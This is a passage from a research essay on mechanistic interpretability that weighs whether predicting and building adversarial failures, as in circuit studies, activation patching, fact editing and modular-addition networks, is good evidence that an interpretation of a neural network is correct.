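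The same method can produce a neat circuit that misrepresents the model, as Jacob Drori showed on other models and tasks in a LessWrong post, *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. In one task, the model must continue a text such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her", whichever matches the name that appears first.

Drori searched for the circuit using only texts in which one name was male and the other female. On such texts, a circuit can choose the right pronoun by matching the gender of the first name or by taking the opposite of the second name's gender. Only the first rule works when both names have the same gender. Drori ran the search 100 times from different starting points, and 77 of the circuits performed well on the original texts. But when both names had the same gender, many of these 77 gave the right pronoun a probability close to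 zero, while the whole model gave it an average probability of 0.81.

Someone who trusted one of the faulty circuits would predict that the model fails on "when Leo was at the store, Peter urged". The model usually gets this right, so testing the prediction would expose the circuit's error. This shows why a small circuit's good performance on the texts used to find it is not enough to show that it explains the model. The bracket circuit's predictions about long lists held for the whole model, so this result does not refute it. Drori also set removed parts to zero instead of their average, and suspects that using averages might have given more faithful circuits.

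### Carrying the one

In arithmetic, a description of a circuit can predict the exact wrong answer a model will give. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a one-layer language model to add two five-digit numbers. People usually start with the units and carry to the left, but the model writes its answer from left to right, so it has to work out the first digit before it writes the others.

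Quirke and Barez concluded from attention patterns and ablations that the model works out a middle digit from three columns. The model adds the two digits in the middle digit's own column. It then checks whether the next column to the right produces a carry or adds up to 9, and whether the column after that produces a carry.

This is enough for 45 + 55, where the units produce a carry, the tens add up to 9 and pass it on, and the hundreds digit becomes 1. In 445 + 555, the carry has to pass through two columns that add up to 9. When the model works out the thousands digit, it takes account of the hundreds and the tens but not the units, where the carry begins. It can therefore be expected to write 0 instead of the correct 1, and the model did have trouble with such sums.

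A test on random sums could easily miss this. Two random digits add up to 9 in 10% of cases and to 10 or more in 45%. In a five-digit sum, a carry that passes through two or more columns can start in any of three columns, so the chance of one is 3 × 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1.35%. A follow-up paper, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024), gives the model's accuracy as 99%, so its overall error rate is close to that figure.

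It is unclear whether the circuit led to the prediction. In their introduction, Quirke and Barez say that analysis predicted the failure and experiments confirmed it. But they first describe the high error on long carries when discussing the training curves, before they explain the model's algorithm. They had sorted the sums by what any method of addition must do, without looking at this network. Anyone who knew that the model writes from left to right could also have guessed that long carries would be difficult.

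According to Quirke and colleagues, the one-layer model answers 555 + 446 with 0901 instead of 1001. The three-column rule gives 0001, because it carries correctly into the hundreds but not into the thousands. A simpler rule, which works out each carry from only the next column to the right, gives 0901. Both rules get the sum wrong, so counting wrong answers would not have revealed the difference. If this answer is typical, the 2023 account correctly identified the kind of sum the model fails on but described the computation slightly wrongly.

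Quirke and colleagues then trained larger models, most with two or three layers, on data with many more long carries. Of 46 models, 29 made fewer than ten mistakes in a million questions. Knowing about the failure was clearly useful, but the improvement is weak evidence for the explanation, because training on more examples of almost any kind of sum a model gets wrong would probably help.

An experiment on the new models' activations provides better evidence. The researchers replaced the activations that represent one decisive carry with activations from a sum in which that carry had the opposite value. Only the answer digit that depended on the carry changed. When they used activations from a sum with the same carry value, the digit stayed the same. They had predicted a specific mistake and produced it, but they did so by changing the network's activations rather than its input.

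Quirke and colleagues mention in passing how a much larger commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds. A 2025 study found circuits in it that combine memorised sums with an estimate of the answer's size. If the estimate fails but the memorised sums do not, the model could give an answer with the right last digit but the wrong size, so this is one kind of error to look for. Quirke and colleagues do not derive or test a failure of this kind.

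### Failures that came before the explanation

Other researchers have started from a model's mistakes and searched for the cause. In *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) studied how GPT-2 small completes three-letter acronyms. Given "The Chief Executive Officer (CE", the correct next letter is "O". They found that three attention heads mattered most for the third letter and seemed to attend to the third word and copy its capital.

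The researchers found difficult words with a gradient attack, without using this account. The attack changed the third word until the model gave a wrong letter, and the researchers collected 1,000 such acronyms. Words beginning with A or S were much more common among them than in the original data. For these words, one of the three heads, called 10.10, pushed the model towards the letter Q.

This gives a possible cause for the mistakes, and a prediction that García-Carrasco and colleagues could have tested. If head 10.10 is responsible, the model should often answer "Q" for new words beginning with A, and ablating the head should correct some of these mistakes. It would also help to measure how strongly the head pushes towards Q on words beginning with A that the model gets right. If it pushes just as strongly on those words, something else must explain why the model fails on only some words.

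Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, tried this kind of explanation on the name task and then checked it in several ways. They gave GPT-2 small 300 sentences, and it failed on 42 of the 45 in which one person gave another "the keys" (93.3%). It failed on 19 of the other 255 (7.5%), which each used one of seven other objects, such as a book or a drink. The researchers noticed this difference during their analysis and had not predicted it.

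The sparse autoencoder feature that best separated failures from successes was labeled "cryptographic keys". Removing this feature from the model's activations lowered accuracy on the "keys" sentences from 6.7% to 4.4%. This counts against the researchers' first explanation, which was that the word "keys" activated the feature and the feature then interfered with the choice of name. They also repeated the study with five different random samples of sentences. The model failed on the "keys" sentences at least 75% of the time in every sample, but this feature was the best predictor of failure in only one.

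The circuit that Wang and colleagues found processes names and doesn't use the object, so it wouldn't lead us to expect failures on sentences about keys. These failures may not be evidence against the circuit, however, because the two teams counted mistakes differently. Wang and colleagues checked only which of the two names scored higher, while Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi counted any first word other than the right name as a failure. After "John gave the keys to", a model might well continue with "the", as in "the keys to the car". That is a reasonable continuation, so some of these failures may not be mistakes. Comparing the two names' logits on the same sentences would show whether the word "keys" disturbs the choice between them.

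### How the predictions compare

The table compares the failures by when and how precisely the researchers predicted them, and by whether activations inside the model behaved as expected.

| Failure | Predicted before the test? | Predicted how much? | Did activations change as predicted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both names repeated | yes | direction only | partly: heads attended to both repeated names |
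| Stray bracket in a comment | yes | which wrong answer | not reported |
| Long nested list | yes | which wrong answer, and how the signal falls with length | yes |
| Long carries in addition | unclear | which sums fail | not reported for the failing sums |
| Acronyms with A or S | no | nothing | no prediction: the head's push towards Q came to light afterwards |
| Sentences with "the keys" | no | nothing | no: removing the suspected feature did not help |

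Wang and colleagues have the best control on the inputs, and Gao and colleagues have the best evidence from inside the model, but neither team has both for the same attack. The name attack would be stronger evidence if the researchers had predicted how the heads would divide their attention between the two repeated names. The bracket attack would be stronger evidence if the researchers had also tested a matched comment without a bracket.

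The bracket circuit also allows a more exact prediction than the one Gao and colleagues report. The threshold θ depends on quantities inside the model that they could measure on short lists. The model should start to treat a list with k opening brackets as flat once its length, n tokens, exceeds k/θ. With θ = 0.15, this should happen at 14 tokens for a list with two opening brackets and at 21 for a list with three. Someone who expected only that long lists are difficult would have no reason to predict these lengths, or that the length at which the model fails grows in proportion to the number of brackets.

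## Can an attack succeed although the interpretation is wrong or missing?

Gao and colleagues used a circuit to predict which lists a model would close wrongly. They could also have found wrong answers without any circuit, by following the gradient of the model's error. If attacks are this easy to make, a successful one is not by itself evidence that an interpretation is correct.

### Attacks that need no interpretation

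The best-known gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method, which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced. It adds the following change to an input x:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

Here θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct label, and J for the network's error, which is large when the network gives y a low probability. The gradient ∇ₓJ lists how fast the error rises as each pixel gets brighter. The sign function reduces each entry to +1 or −1 (or 0 if the pixel has no effect). The attack therefore changes each pixel by the same small amount, ε, brightening or darkening it depending on which increases the error.

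To see why such small changes matter, take a single weighted sum w·x. If the attacker sets η = ε · sign(w), the sum rises by

w·η = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn,

where m is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels consists of n = 150,528 numbers. If m is 0.01 and each number changes by one brightness level out of 255, the sum rises by about 5.9. With random signs, most of the changes would cancel out. The typical effect would then be about εm√n, or 0.015, if the weights are of similar size.

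The attack works on almost any undefended network because it needs only an input with many numbers and a slope, which standard software can compute. Ordinary training does not include such coordinated changes, so it does little to make a network resist them. In the 2014 experiments, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, reports error rates of 63% to 69% on ImageNet.

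Suppose someone claims that a certain neuron detects fur and offers a successful gradient attack as proof. The attack would work about nine times in ten whether or not the neuron detects fur. P(A | I) and P(A | not I) are therefore equal, so the success is no evidence for the claim.

The 2014 paper did derive its attack from an interpretation, but one about networks in general. It argued that they behave too much like linear functions to resist such changes, and it counted the attack's success as evidence for this view. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption of linearity. Many networks are exactly linear within small regions of the input space and change slope at the borders. If the assumption held strictly, an image and its altered version would lie in the same region. The paper found that they lay in different regions, and that the slope changed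 more often in the direction of the attack than in random directions.

This refutes the strict assumption, but a function can change slope many times and still stay close to a straight line. The attack works equally well whichever view is correct.

### Four ways an attack can mislead

An attack built from a specific interpretation can also be poor evidence for it. The attacker may have searched until something worked, or the input may have caused the mistake for a reason other than the one the interpretation gives. Several incompatible interpretations may predict the same attack, or the interpretation may be so vague that any failure fits it.

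Trying many attacks and reporting only a success weakens the evidence for an interpretation. Suppose a pasted object succeeds 60% of the time if the interpretation is right and 10% of the time if it is wrong. One success in one attempt favours the interpretation by 6 to 1. If the researcher makes ten independent attempts and reports only that something worked, the ratio falls to about 1.5 to 1, because at least one success would be likely even if the interpretation were wrong. If exactly one of the ten attempts worked, the full record would favour the interpretation being wrong by about 250 to 1, but a reader who saw only the success would conclude that it was right.

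Mu and Andreas pasted an igloo into a corridor because a neuron that raised the score of "clean room" also responded to igloos. But an igloo is also white, has the texture of packed snow, and covers part of the corridor, and any of these could have caused the mistake instead. The table shows which answer to expect from the network for each of four patches, depending on what caused the mistake.

| Patch | Covering the corridor | Colour | Texture | The whole object |
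|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey patch of the same outline | clean room | corridor | corridor | corridor |
| Plain patch in the igloo's colours | clean room | clean room | corridor | corridor |
| Igloo cut into small tiles and shuffled | clean room | clean room | clean room | corridor |
| Intact igloo | clean room | clean room | clean room | clean room |

The intact igloo leads to the same answer in every column, so it doesn't help distinguish the four causes. The finding that very small igloos were less reliable doesn't help either. The grey patch controls for covering alone, the plain coloured patch controls for colour, and the shuffled tiles control for texture.

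Covering part of a picture rarely makes a network give it a particular wrong label chosen at random. When Casper and colleagues pasted in pieces cut from the middle of target-class photographs, the network's average confidence in the target class was 0.0018. Covering could have a much larger effect if the target class was already the network's second choice.

A wrong explanation can also accompany a real success, as it did when Hernandez and colleagues overlooked that the label "amphibian" covers amphibious vehicles.

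Incompatible interpretations of a neuron can predict the same attack. For example, Mu and Andreas's "bullring" neuron in fact responds to most kinds of sports field. Pasting a bullring into an image should activate the neuron whether it detects only bullrings or most sports fields, so success would not show which interpretation is right. Pasting in a tennis court would distinguish them, because only the broader interpretation predicts that the neuron will activate.

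*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) examines a method for matching a network to an algorithm. Researchers use a map to translate the network's activations into the algorithm's variables, then swap activations between inputs and check whether the answers change as the algorithm predicts. The paper proves that a suitable map always exists if the map may be complicated enough. In its experiments, such maps matched algorithms even to networks that could not solve the task. Passing this test therefore does not identify the algorithm a network uses, unless researchers limit the maps they allow.

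A vague interpretation does not predict any particular attack. "The classifier is misled by colourful objects" would fit the result whether adding a traffic light to a picture of a bee changed the label to fly, spider or bus. Undefended networks are so easy to fool that an example seeming to confirm this interpretation will soon turn up. "A bee plus coloured balls means a fly" is more specific, because it allows only the label fly.

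### Switching an answer through an unused pathway

Researchers have found the same problem when they manipulate a network's activations instead of its input. In activation patching, they run a model on one input, copy some of its activations, and insert them while the model processes another input. They can also copy only the part that lies along one direction v. If h is the list of activations for the current input and h′ the list for the other, and v has length one, the patched list is

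h + (v·h′ − v·h)v.

If the answer changes as though some feature of the input had changed, it is tempting to conclude that v represents this feature.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, use a three-neuron network to show why this can be wrong. For an input x, the neurons have the activations (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first neuron varies with the input but is not connected to the output. The second is connected to the output but is always zero. Only the third passes the input on.

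Patching the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 from the input 5 into the input 1 changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. Changing the third neuron's activation to 5 would have the same effect on the output, but that activation is still 1. The output changes because the patch turns variation in the disconnected neuron into activity on a connection that the network never normally uses.

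Makelov and colleagues then looked for this effect in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model must choose between two names. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction by gradient descent until patching it has the desired effect, in this case making the model prefer the wrong name. They trained one direction in a layer of neurons that had seemed to contribute little to the task, and another in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads and adds to. To check for overfitting, they tested both directions on new names and sentence patterns.

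The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, and how often the model switched to the wrong one. A reduction of 100% means that, on average, no preference remained.

| What they patched | Neurons: reduction | Neurons: switched | Residual stream: reduction | Residual stream: switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
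| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| All activations at that place | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects, as expected if the direction represents something the model uses. In the layer of neurons, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself. Copying the entire layer slightly strengthened the right answer. Makelov and colleagues also replaced this layer's weights with random numbers and found a direction with a stronger effect than before.

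Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include the developers of distributed alignment search, argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that the test for an illusion also rejects good directions. When they removed the disconnected part of the third neuron's direction in the tiny network, patching what was left gave 1.8 instead of 5.

This objection depends on Wu and colleagues' choice to leave the remaining vector at its reduced length of about 0.45. Rescaling it to length one, as the patching formula requires, makes the output 5 again. But the misleading direction then also gives 5, because only one direction in this network can affect the output. The tiny network therefore shows how an illusion can arise, but not whether the test detects it reliably.

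Their other objections concern the real models. In their view, a patch that switches only 4.2% of answers has failed to find anything, since the same method switched about 70% in the residual stream. They also point out that a large percentage reduction may mean very little. If a model barely prefers the right name, at 50.5%, lowering this to 50.25% counts as a reduction of about 50%. Makelov and colleagues had argued that partial effects still matter, because a few components of this size could together switch the answer.

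Makelov and colleagues also found directions that changed the facts a model stated, for example by making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues object that each of these directions was trained and tested on a single pair of facts, so it may only produce one answer. This criticism of that experiment is fair, but it does not apply to the name task, which used new sentences for testing.

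Later work has mostly supported the warning. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) distinguishes interventions that harmlessly produce unusual activations from those that activate "hidden pathways" that are inactive on natural inputs. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares the effect of trained directions with that of copying the entire state at the same place. In six small language models, the trained direction had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of 18,221 places. At 4,300 places, it changed the output even though copying the entire state had no significant positive effect. Most of these changes were small.

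They also prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In the layer that Makelov and colleagues patched, the rest would have to contribute about −55 percentage points to bring the part's 46.7% down to the whole's −8%.

Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess to the training objective, which usually rewards ever larger effects. They tested this at the last state before the output, where copying the whole state has the same effect as replacing the whole input. With the usual objective, the typical trained direction had between 1.64 and 3 times that effect, depending on the model. When they instead trained directions to match the effect, the typical direction came within 3% of it.

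Adversarial inputs avoid part of this problem because they have to pass through the network's earlier layers, whereas a patch can impose a combination of activations that no input would produce. But an image optimised by computer may still activate a pathway that ordinary photographs never use, which is a good reason to prefer attacks made from natural objects.

### Editing a fact where the model does not seem to store it

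Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* whether finding where a model stores a fact shows where to change it. They studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, could complete correctly.

They used causal tracing to locate a fact. They added noise to the subject's name until the model no longer gave the right answer, restored the original activations in five neighbouring layers, and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. In one example, the noise reduced the model's probability for "Seattle" as the location of the Space Needle from 0.923 to 0.001. They then used the editing method ROME to change the weights of one layer so that the model would give a chosen false answer.

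Tracing was little help in choosing where to edit, because edits did not reliably work better in the layers where it found the fact. The correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13 in layer 6, which ROME normally edits, and close to zero in most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

One reason might be that there was little left for tracing to predict, since ROME achieved 99% of the possible change in layer 6 and more than 96% in every other layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, yet tracing never explained more than another 3.2%.

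Hase and colleagues suggest that causal tracing and editing answer different questions, and that an edit in one layer can override information from others. They do not conclude that causal tracing is wrong. Makelov and colleagues found that a ROME edit is often nearly equivalent to an intervention along one direction, and they propose a more specific mechanism, that the edit may work by activating an unused pathway. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention achieved less than 0.1% of the possible change.

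Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar gap for truthfulness. Earlier researchers had picked 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads because their activations best separated true answers from false ones. A simple edit to these heads made the model more truthful than the same edit to random heads. When Wang and Veitch optimised the edits, random heads often worked just as well, so success no longer depended on choosing the right heads. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time. For five of them, editing that head alone worked as well as retraining the whole model, although none of the five separated true from false answers particularly well.

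Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, defend a different kind of localisation. They agree that methods like causal tracing often do no better than updating the entire model. But they also looked for the layers that add a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays, to the model's internal description of a person, and edited only those layers. When they tested the new facts with multiple-choice questions, these edits beat the others by more than 40% in accuracy.

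They also retrained the edited models on half of the original facts and tested them on the other half. The models recovered only about 20% of the supposedly forgotten facts, compared with up to 63% after edits guided by causal tracing. The advantage was small when they edited all the athletes in one sport at once. The location of the edit mattered most on questions that differed from those used to make it.

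Causal tracing may also be too unstable to identify a single layer. According to *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), it placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the sentence's wording.

### How much blind search can explain

Defenders of the failure-building test can accept all this but argue that some attacks are very hard to find without understanding the network. A gradient attack can adjust every pixel, and a trained patch can take any direction in a layer. Someone who may use only photographs of natural objects, and must name the wrong label in advance, has much less freedom. If they must also predict how the size of the failure changes, they are even less likely to succeed by luck.

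In the experiments described earlier, blind attempts rarely succeeded when the two labels had little in common. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell tried to confuse clothing with traffic-related classes, and only one of 1,000 natural patches worked, even though a program had selected them. When Gandelsman and colleagues designed scenes from random neurons, on average at most 1.3 in 100 pictures fooled CLIP. If blind attempts succeed 1% of the time and a correct interpretation leads to success 40% of the time, one success at the first attempt favours the interpretation by 40 to 1.

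This argument depends on the number of attempts. If only one natural image in 10,000 worked, a search through the 265,457 images in that collection would still find about 27. A natural object that works is therefore good evidence only if researchers used the interpretation, rather than a search, to choose it. For labels as similar as "grey whale" and "great white shark", blind attempts probably succeed more often, but none of the studies discussed here measures how often.

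The table applies this standard to the main cases. For each one, it lists the closest control the researchers published and another explanation that the control leaves open.

| Researchers | Attack | Closest published control | Explanation still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carter and colleagues | baseball on a grey whale | patches of random noise | many small objects would work |
| Mu and Andreas | igloo in a corridor | none | covering, colour or texture |
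| Hernandez and colleagues | military vehicle called an "amphibian" | none | the label also fits vehicles |
| Goh and colleagues | "trash" printed on photographs | other words, which led to other labels | CLIP reads text, whatever single neurons do |
| Casper and colleagues | traffic light beside a bee | none with other objects | brightness or shape, helped by a favourable selection of examples |
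| Gandelsman and colleagues | scenes based on neurons' words | random neurons and merely similar words | chance, for birds and frogs |
| Pearce and colleagues | mask for the digit 3 | the same mask with shuffled pixels | any pattern with similar structure would work |
| Wang and colleagues | extra sentence about Mary | the same sentence about John | a preference for the less frequent name |
| Gao and colleagues | long nested lists | none on the input | another effect of length |

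Nearly all of these researchers named the wrong answer beforehand, so their attacks are better evidence than a gradient attack that accepts any wrong label. Their controls vary much more. The igloo and traffic light attacks use natural objects but have no comparison patches, so they support only the broad claim that something about the object misleads the network.

Searching for an attack that works does not always make the result doubtful. Goh and colleagues may have tried many printed words before choosing "trash", but luck can't explain why it then worked on 95.4% of 1,000 photographs.

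Gandelsman and colleagues come closest to measuring what an interpretation adds to blind search, because they used the same procedure on random neurons as on the relevant ones. The difference in success supports their descriptions of the 100 selected neurons only as a group, so many individual descriptions could be wrong.

The masks for the digit 3 meet the standard less well. Pearce and colleagues chose the digit in advance, but a mask is not a natural object. In the two-pixel example, a gradient step of the same length also changed the answer.

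Only Gao and colleagues predicted how an internal signal would change with the input. A blind search for wrongly closed lists would not have revealed that relationship. They also have evidence for their circuits that does not depend on any attack. When they removed only the few parts that belong to a circuit, the model did much worse on the task. The bracket circuit is therefore unlikely to be an unused pathway like the one in the tiny network, where removing the second neuron would change nothing.

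## Can an interpretation be right although no attack comes of it?

Requiring an attack can also lead researchers to reject true interpretations. The simplest case is a network that never makes a mistake.

### A network with nothing to exploit

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied networks that add two whole numbers modulo 59, which means dividing the sum by 59 and giving the remainder. The network they examined most closely gives the right answer for all 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible inputs, so nobody can build an input that it gets wrong, however well they understand it.

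Yip and colleagues can still explain how it works. The network first converts the numbers into sines and cosines at a few frequencies. For one such frequency ω, the neurons together approximate the integral

∫ max(0, cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(ωc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(ω(a + b − c)),

where a and b are the numbers to add, c is a possible answer, and φ runs from −π to π. Each neuron contributes the area of one thin rectangle under the curve. The result is largest when c is the correct sum, so the correct answer gets the highest score. The 2φ in the formula requires the angle in each neuron's output weights to be twice the angle in its input weights, and the trained weights fit this almost exactly (R² above 0.99).

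A defender of the strict standard could reply that such networks do fail on inputs they were never meant to receive. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained a similar network to add modulo 113, also with 100% accuracy. Each number enters the network as a list of 113 entries, with a 1 in the number's own place and 0 everywhere else. They allowed small changes to all the entries of one list. Because they knew which frequencies the network used, they could add waves of those frequencies without using a gradient. For 0 + 0, a change of length 0.22 built this way produced a wrong answer. A gradient attack needed a length of 0.17, and changing a single entry needed 0.97.

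Here the test of building a failure succeeds on a network with perfect accuracy. But the altered list no longer represents a whole number, and a program that passes only whole numbers to the network would never produce it. So whether a failure exists depends on which inputs count, and anyone who applies the test has to state that in advance. If only pairs of whole numbers count, the explanation in terms of waves is still true, but it can't be used to build an attack.

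### When other parts make up for a weakness

An interpretation of one part of a network may correctly identify a weakness that never leads to a wrong answer. In the network that adds modulo 59, the main contribution of frequency ω to the score of answer c is roughly proportional to

|cos(ω(a − b)/2)| · cos(ω(a + b − c)).

The first factor is the same for every answer, so when it is close to zero, this frequency does little to separate the correct answer from the others. For one of the network's frequencies, ω = 2π × 12/59, the factor falls to about 0.03 when a − b is 27. Someone who knew only this formula might try to make the network err with 30 + 3, but the attempt would fail.

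Besides the network's other frequencies, a second reason for this is that the same neurons also carry weaker waves of twice the main frequency. Yip and colleagues calculated that these waves raise the correct answer's score where the main contribution is small. The formula fitted the scores almost perfectly for the part of the computation it describes (R² = 0.99), but it fitted the network's total scores less well (0.86) than a formula without the weak spot (0.98). A failed attack would be a sign that the interpretation is incomplete, but it wouldn't show that the interpretation is false of the part it describes.

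The same can happen in an image classifier. Suppose a neuron responds to igloos, and pasting one into an image raises its activation by 4. If its weight to "clean room" is 0.5 higher than its weight to "corridor", then "clean room" gains 2 points on "corridor". This isn't enough to change the answer if "corridor" was ahead by 5. A researcher who predicted a gain of 2 has still described the neuron correctly, and could confirm this by looking at the scores.

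The name task is a real example. The extra sentence about Mary usually did not make GPT-2 small choose the wrong name, but it greatly reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one.

### Why an attack fails

A failed attack is usually much weaker evidence than a successful one. At the success rates assumed earlier, 40% for attacks based on a correct interpretation and 1% for blind attempts, one success favours the interpretation by 40 to 1, but one failure counts against it by only 0.99/0.60, or 1.65 to 1. Ten independent failures would raise this to about 150 to 1, but if the network is robust, attacks on it are not independent, because its robustness may make them all fail.

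To find out why an attack failed, researchers can check the steps between input and answer separately:

| Check | Interpretation is false | Network is robust | Search was poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the part respond as claimed to new, ordinary inputs? | no, if the claim about what it detects is wrong | yes | yes |
| Does changing its activation by hand shift the scores as claimed? | no, if the claim about its effect is wrong | yes, but too little to change the answer | yes, and enough to change the answer |
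| Does a stronger search find the predicted failure? | no, though it may find others | no, or only with larger changes to the input | yes |

The second check needs some care, since changing activations by hand can also activate a pathway that the network never normally uses.

Stevinson and colleagues made the addition network modulo 113 more robust by retraining it with a method designed to guarantee correct answers under small changes. Before retraining, none of its answers survived an attack that could change each entry by up to 0.002, and afterwards 96% did. Larger changes still fooled it, through the same frequencies as before. Someone who had tried only small changes on the retrained network might have rejected a correct interpretation.

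A search can also fail because the gradient is zero. Take a neuron that computes max(0, x − 1) when x is 0.5. Its output stays at zero if x changes slightly, so a gradient attack has no direction in which to move x, although raising x to 2 would give an output of 1. To avoid this, Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, add a little random noise to each input before they compute the gradient.

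Still, repeated failed searches cannot prove that a failure does not exist. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) combines attacks with verifiers, programs that check a whole range of inputs at once. An attack shows that the worst case is at least as bad as the example it found, and a verifier can prove that the worst case is no worse than some limit. If a verifier rules out the predicted failure, a better search would not have found it.

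### Proving that failures are rare

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use an interpretation to prove that a network answers at least a certain share of inputs correctly, whereas an attack would use it to make the network fail. A better interpretation should make the proof shorter or the guaranteed share higher.

They trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴ possible sequences, about 16.8 million. Running a network on all of them proves its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92% across the 151 networks. This proof requires no understanding of the network, but it takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations, or 140 trillion.

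The interpretation is that the attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to into the answer. Each number receives about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one lower. In the sequence 40, 39, 39, 39, the 40 should therefore receive 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or 53%, of the attention. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and neither does a direct connection from the last number to the output.

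This allows Gross and colleagues to shorten the proof in stages. They first prove that a network of this kind must be right on a mixed sequence if it is right on certain simpler ones, which have the same largest and last numbers and at most one other value from the original sequence. To cover 50, 20, 31, 7, for example, they check sequences such as 50, 20, 20, 7 and 50, 31, 31, 7. Since order hardly matters, they can also assume the worst order instead of trying each one. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the number of possible values instead of the fourth power.

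The proof then uses the fact that attention depends mostly on a number's size. Numbers well below the largest receive little attention, so the proof can treat them alike by assuming that the most harmful one is present. If the network would still be right, the proof covers all these cases at once. If not, it counts them all as wrong, although the network may get many of them right.

Knowing which quantities barely vary helps limit this pessimism. Suppose the correct answer's lead is the sum of two terms, f and g. In an invented example, f is 10 if the largest number is even and 0 if it is odd, while g averages 0 if the largest number is even and 10 if it is odd. Whatever the other numbers are, g stays within 1 of its average, so the sum is always at least 9. But a proof that takes the worst case of each term separately gives 0 − 1 = −1, because it combines the f for an odd number with the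 g for an even one. If the researchers move g's average into the first term, that term is always 10, the remainder is at least −1, and the proof gives 9. In one group of proofs, this step doubled the guaranteed accuracy.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also treat all much smaller numbers alike | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
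| The same, without moving averages between terms | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Also reduce attention to its main pattern | 2²² | 67.5% |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The guarantees from the shorter proofs drop much more. The networks are the same in every row, so the guarantees drop because each proof has to use the worst case for the parts of the computation that the interpretation leaves unexplained.

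The guarantees also depended on how well the interpretation fitted each network. Some proofs replace the head's full table of attention scores with a single pattern in which attention depends only on a number's size. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks whose tables were closer to such a pattern. The relationship was moderate even for the kind of proof that showed it most clearly, where R² was 0.41.

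This method can be too strict as well. Gross and colleagues separately simplified each of the weight tables behind the attention scores, and each simplification introduced only a small error. But they could not explain briefly why these errors do not add up, so their proof had to assume that they do, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that random errors may often stay small across a network's layers for no reason that can be explained briefly. If so, a largely correct interpretation of a large network may never lead to a useful proof.

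### What later proofs have achieved

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) uses proofs to help decide between competing interpretations. The networks receive two ways of reordering five objects and must name the single reordering that has the same effect as applying both. Earlier researchers had published two explanations of how such networks do this. Wu and colleagues proposed a third that combines them, and tried to turn their own explanation and one of the older ones into proofs for 100 networks.

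The older explanation guaranteed an accuracy of 0% for every network. The new one guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time it took to check every input. For roughly half of the networks, the new explanation also guaranteed only 0%. The researchers inspected these networks and found that many departed from the explanation in specific ways. In some, for example, a quantity that the explanation treats as constant varied from neuron to neuron.

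An attack could hardly have revealed this difference, because the networks had an average accuracy of 100% whether or not the explanation fitted them. Experiments on activations did not reveal the weakness of the older explanation either. Wu and colleagues repeated its supporters' experiments on a network they knew it could not explain, and the results again supported it.

They caution that a high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but a uselessly low one is only weak evidence against it. Researchers have to make choices when they translate an informal explanation into a proof, and a needlessly pessimistic choice can make the guarantee useless even if the explanation is right. Similarly, a failed attack is weaker evidence against an interpretation than a successful attack is for it.

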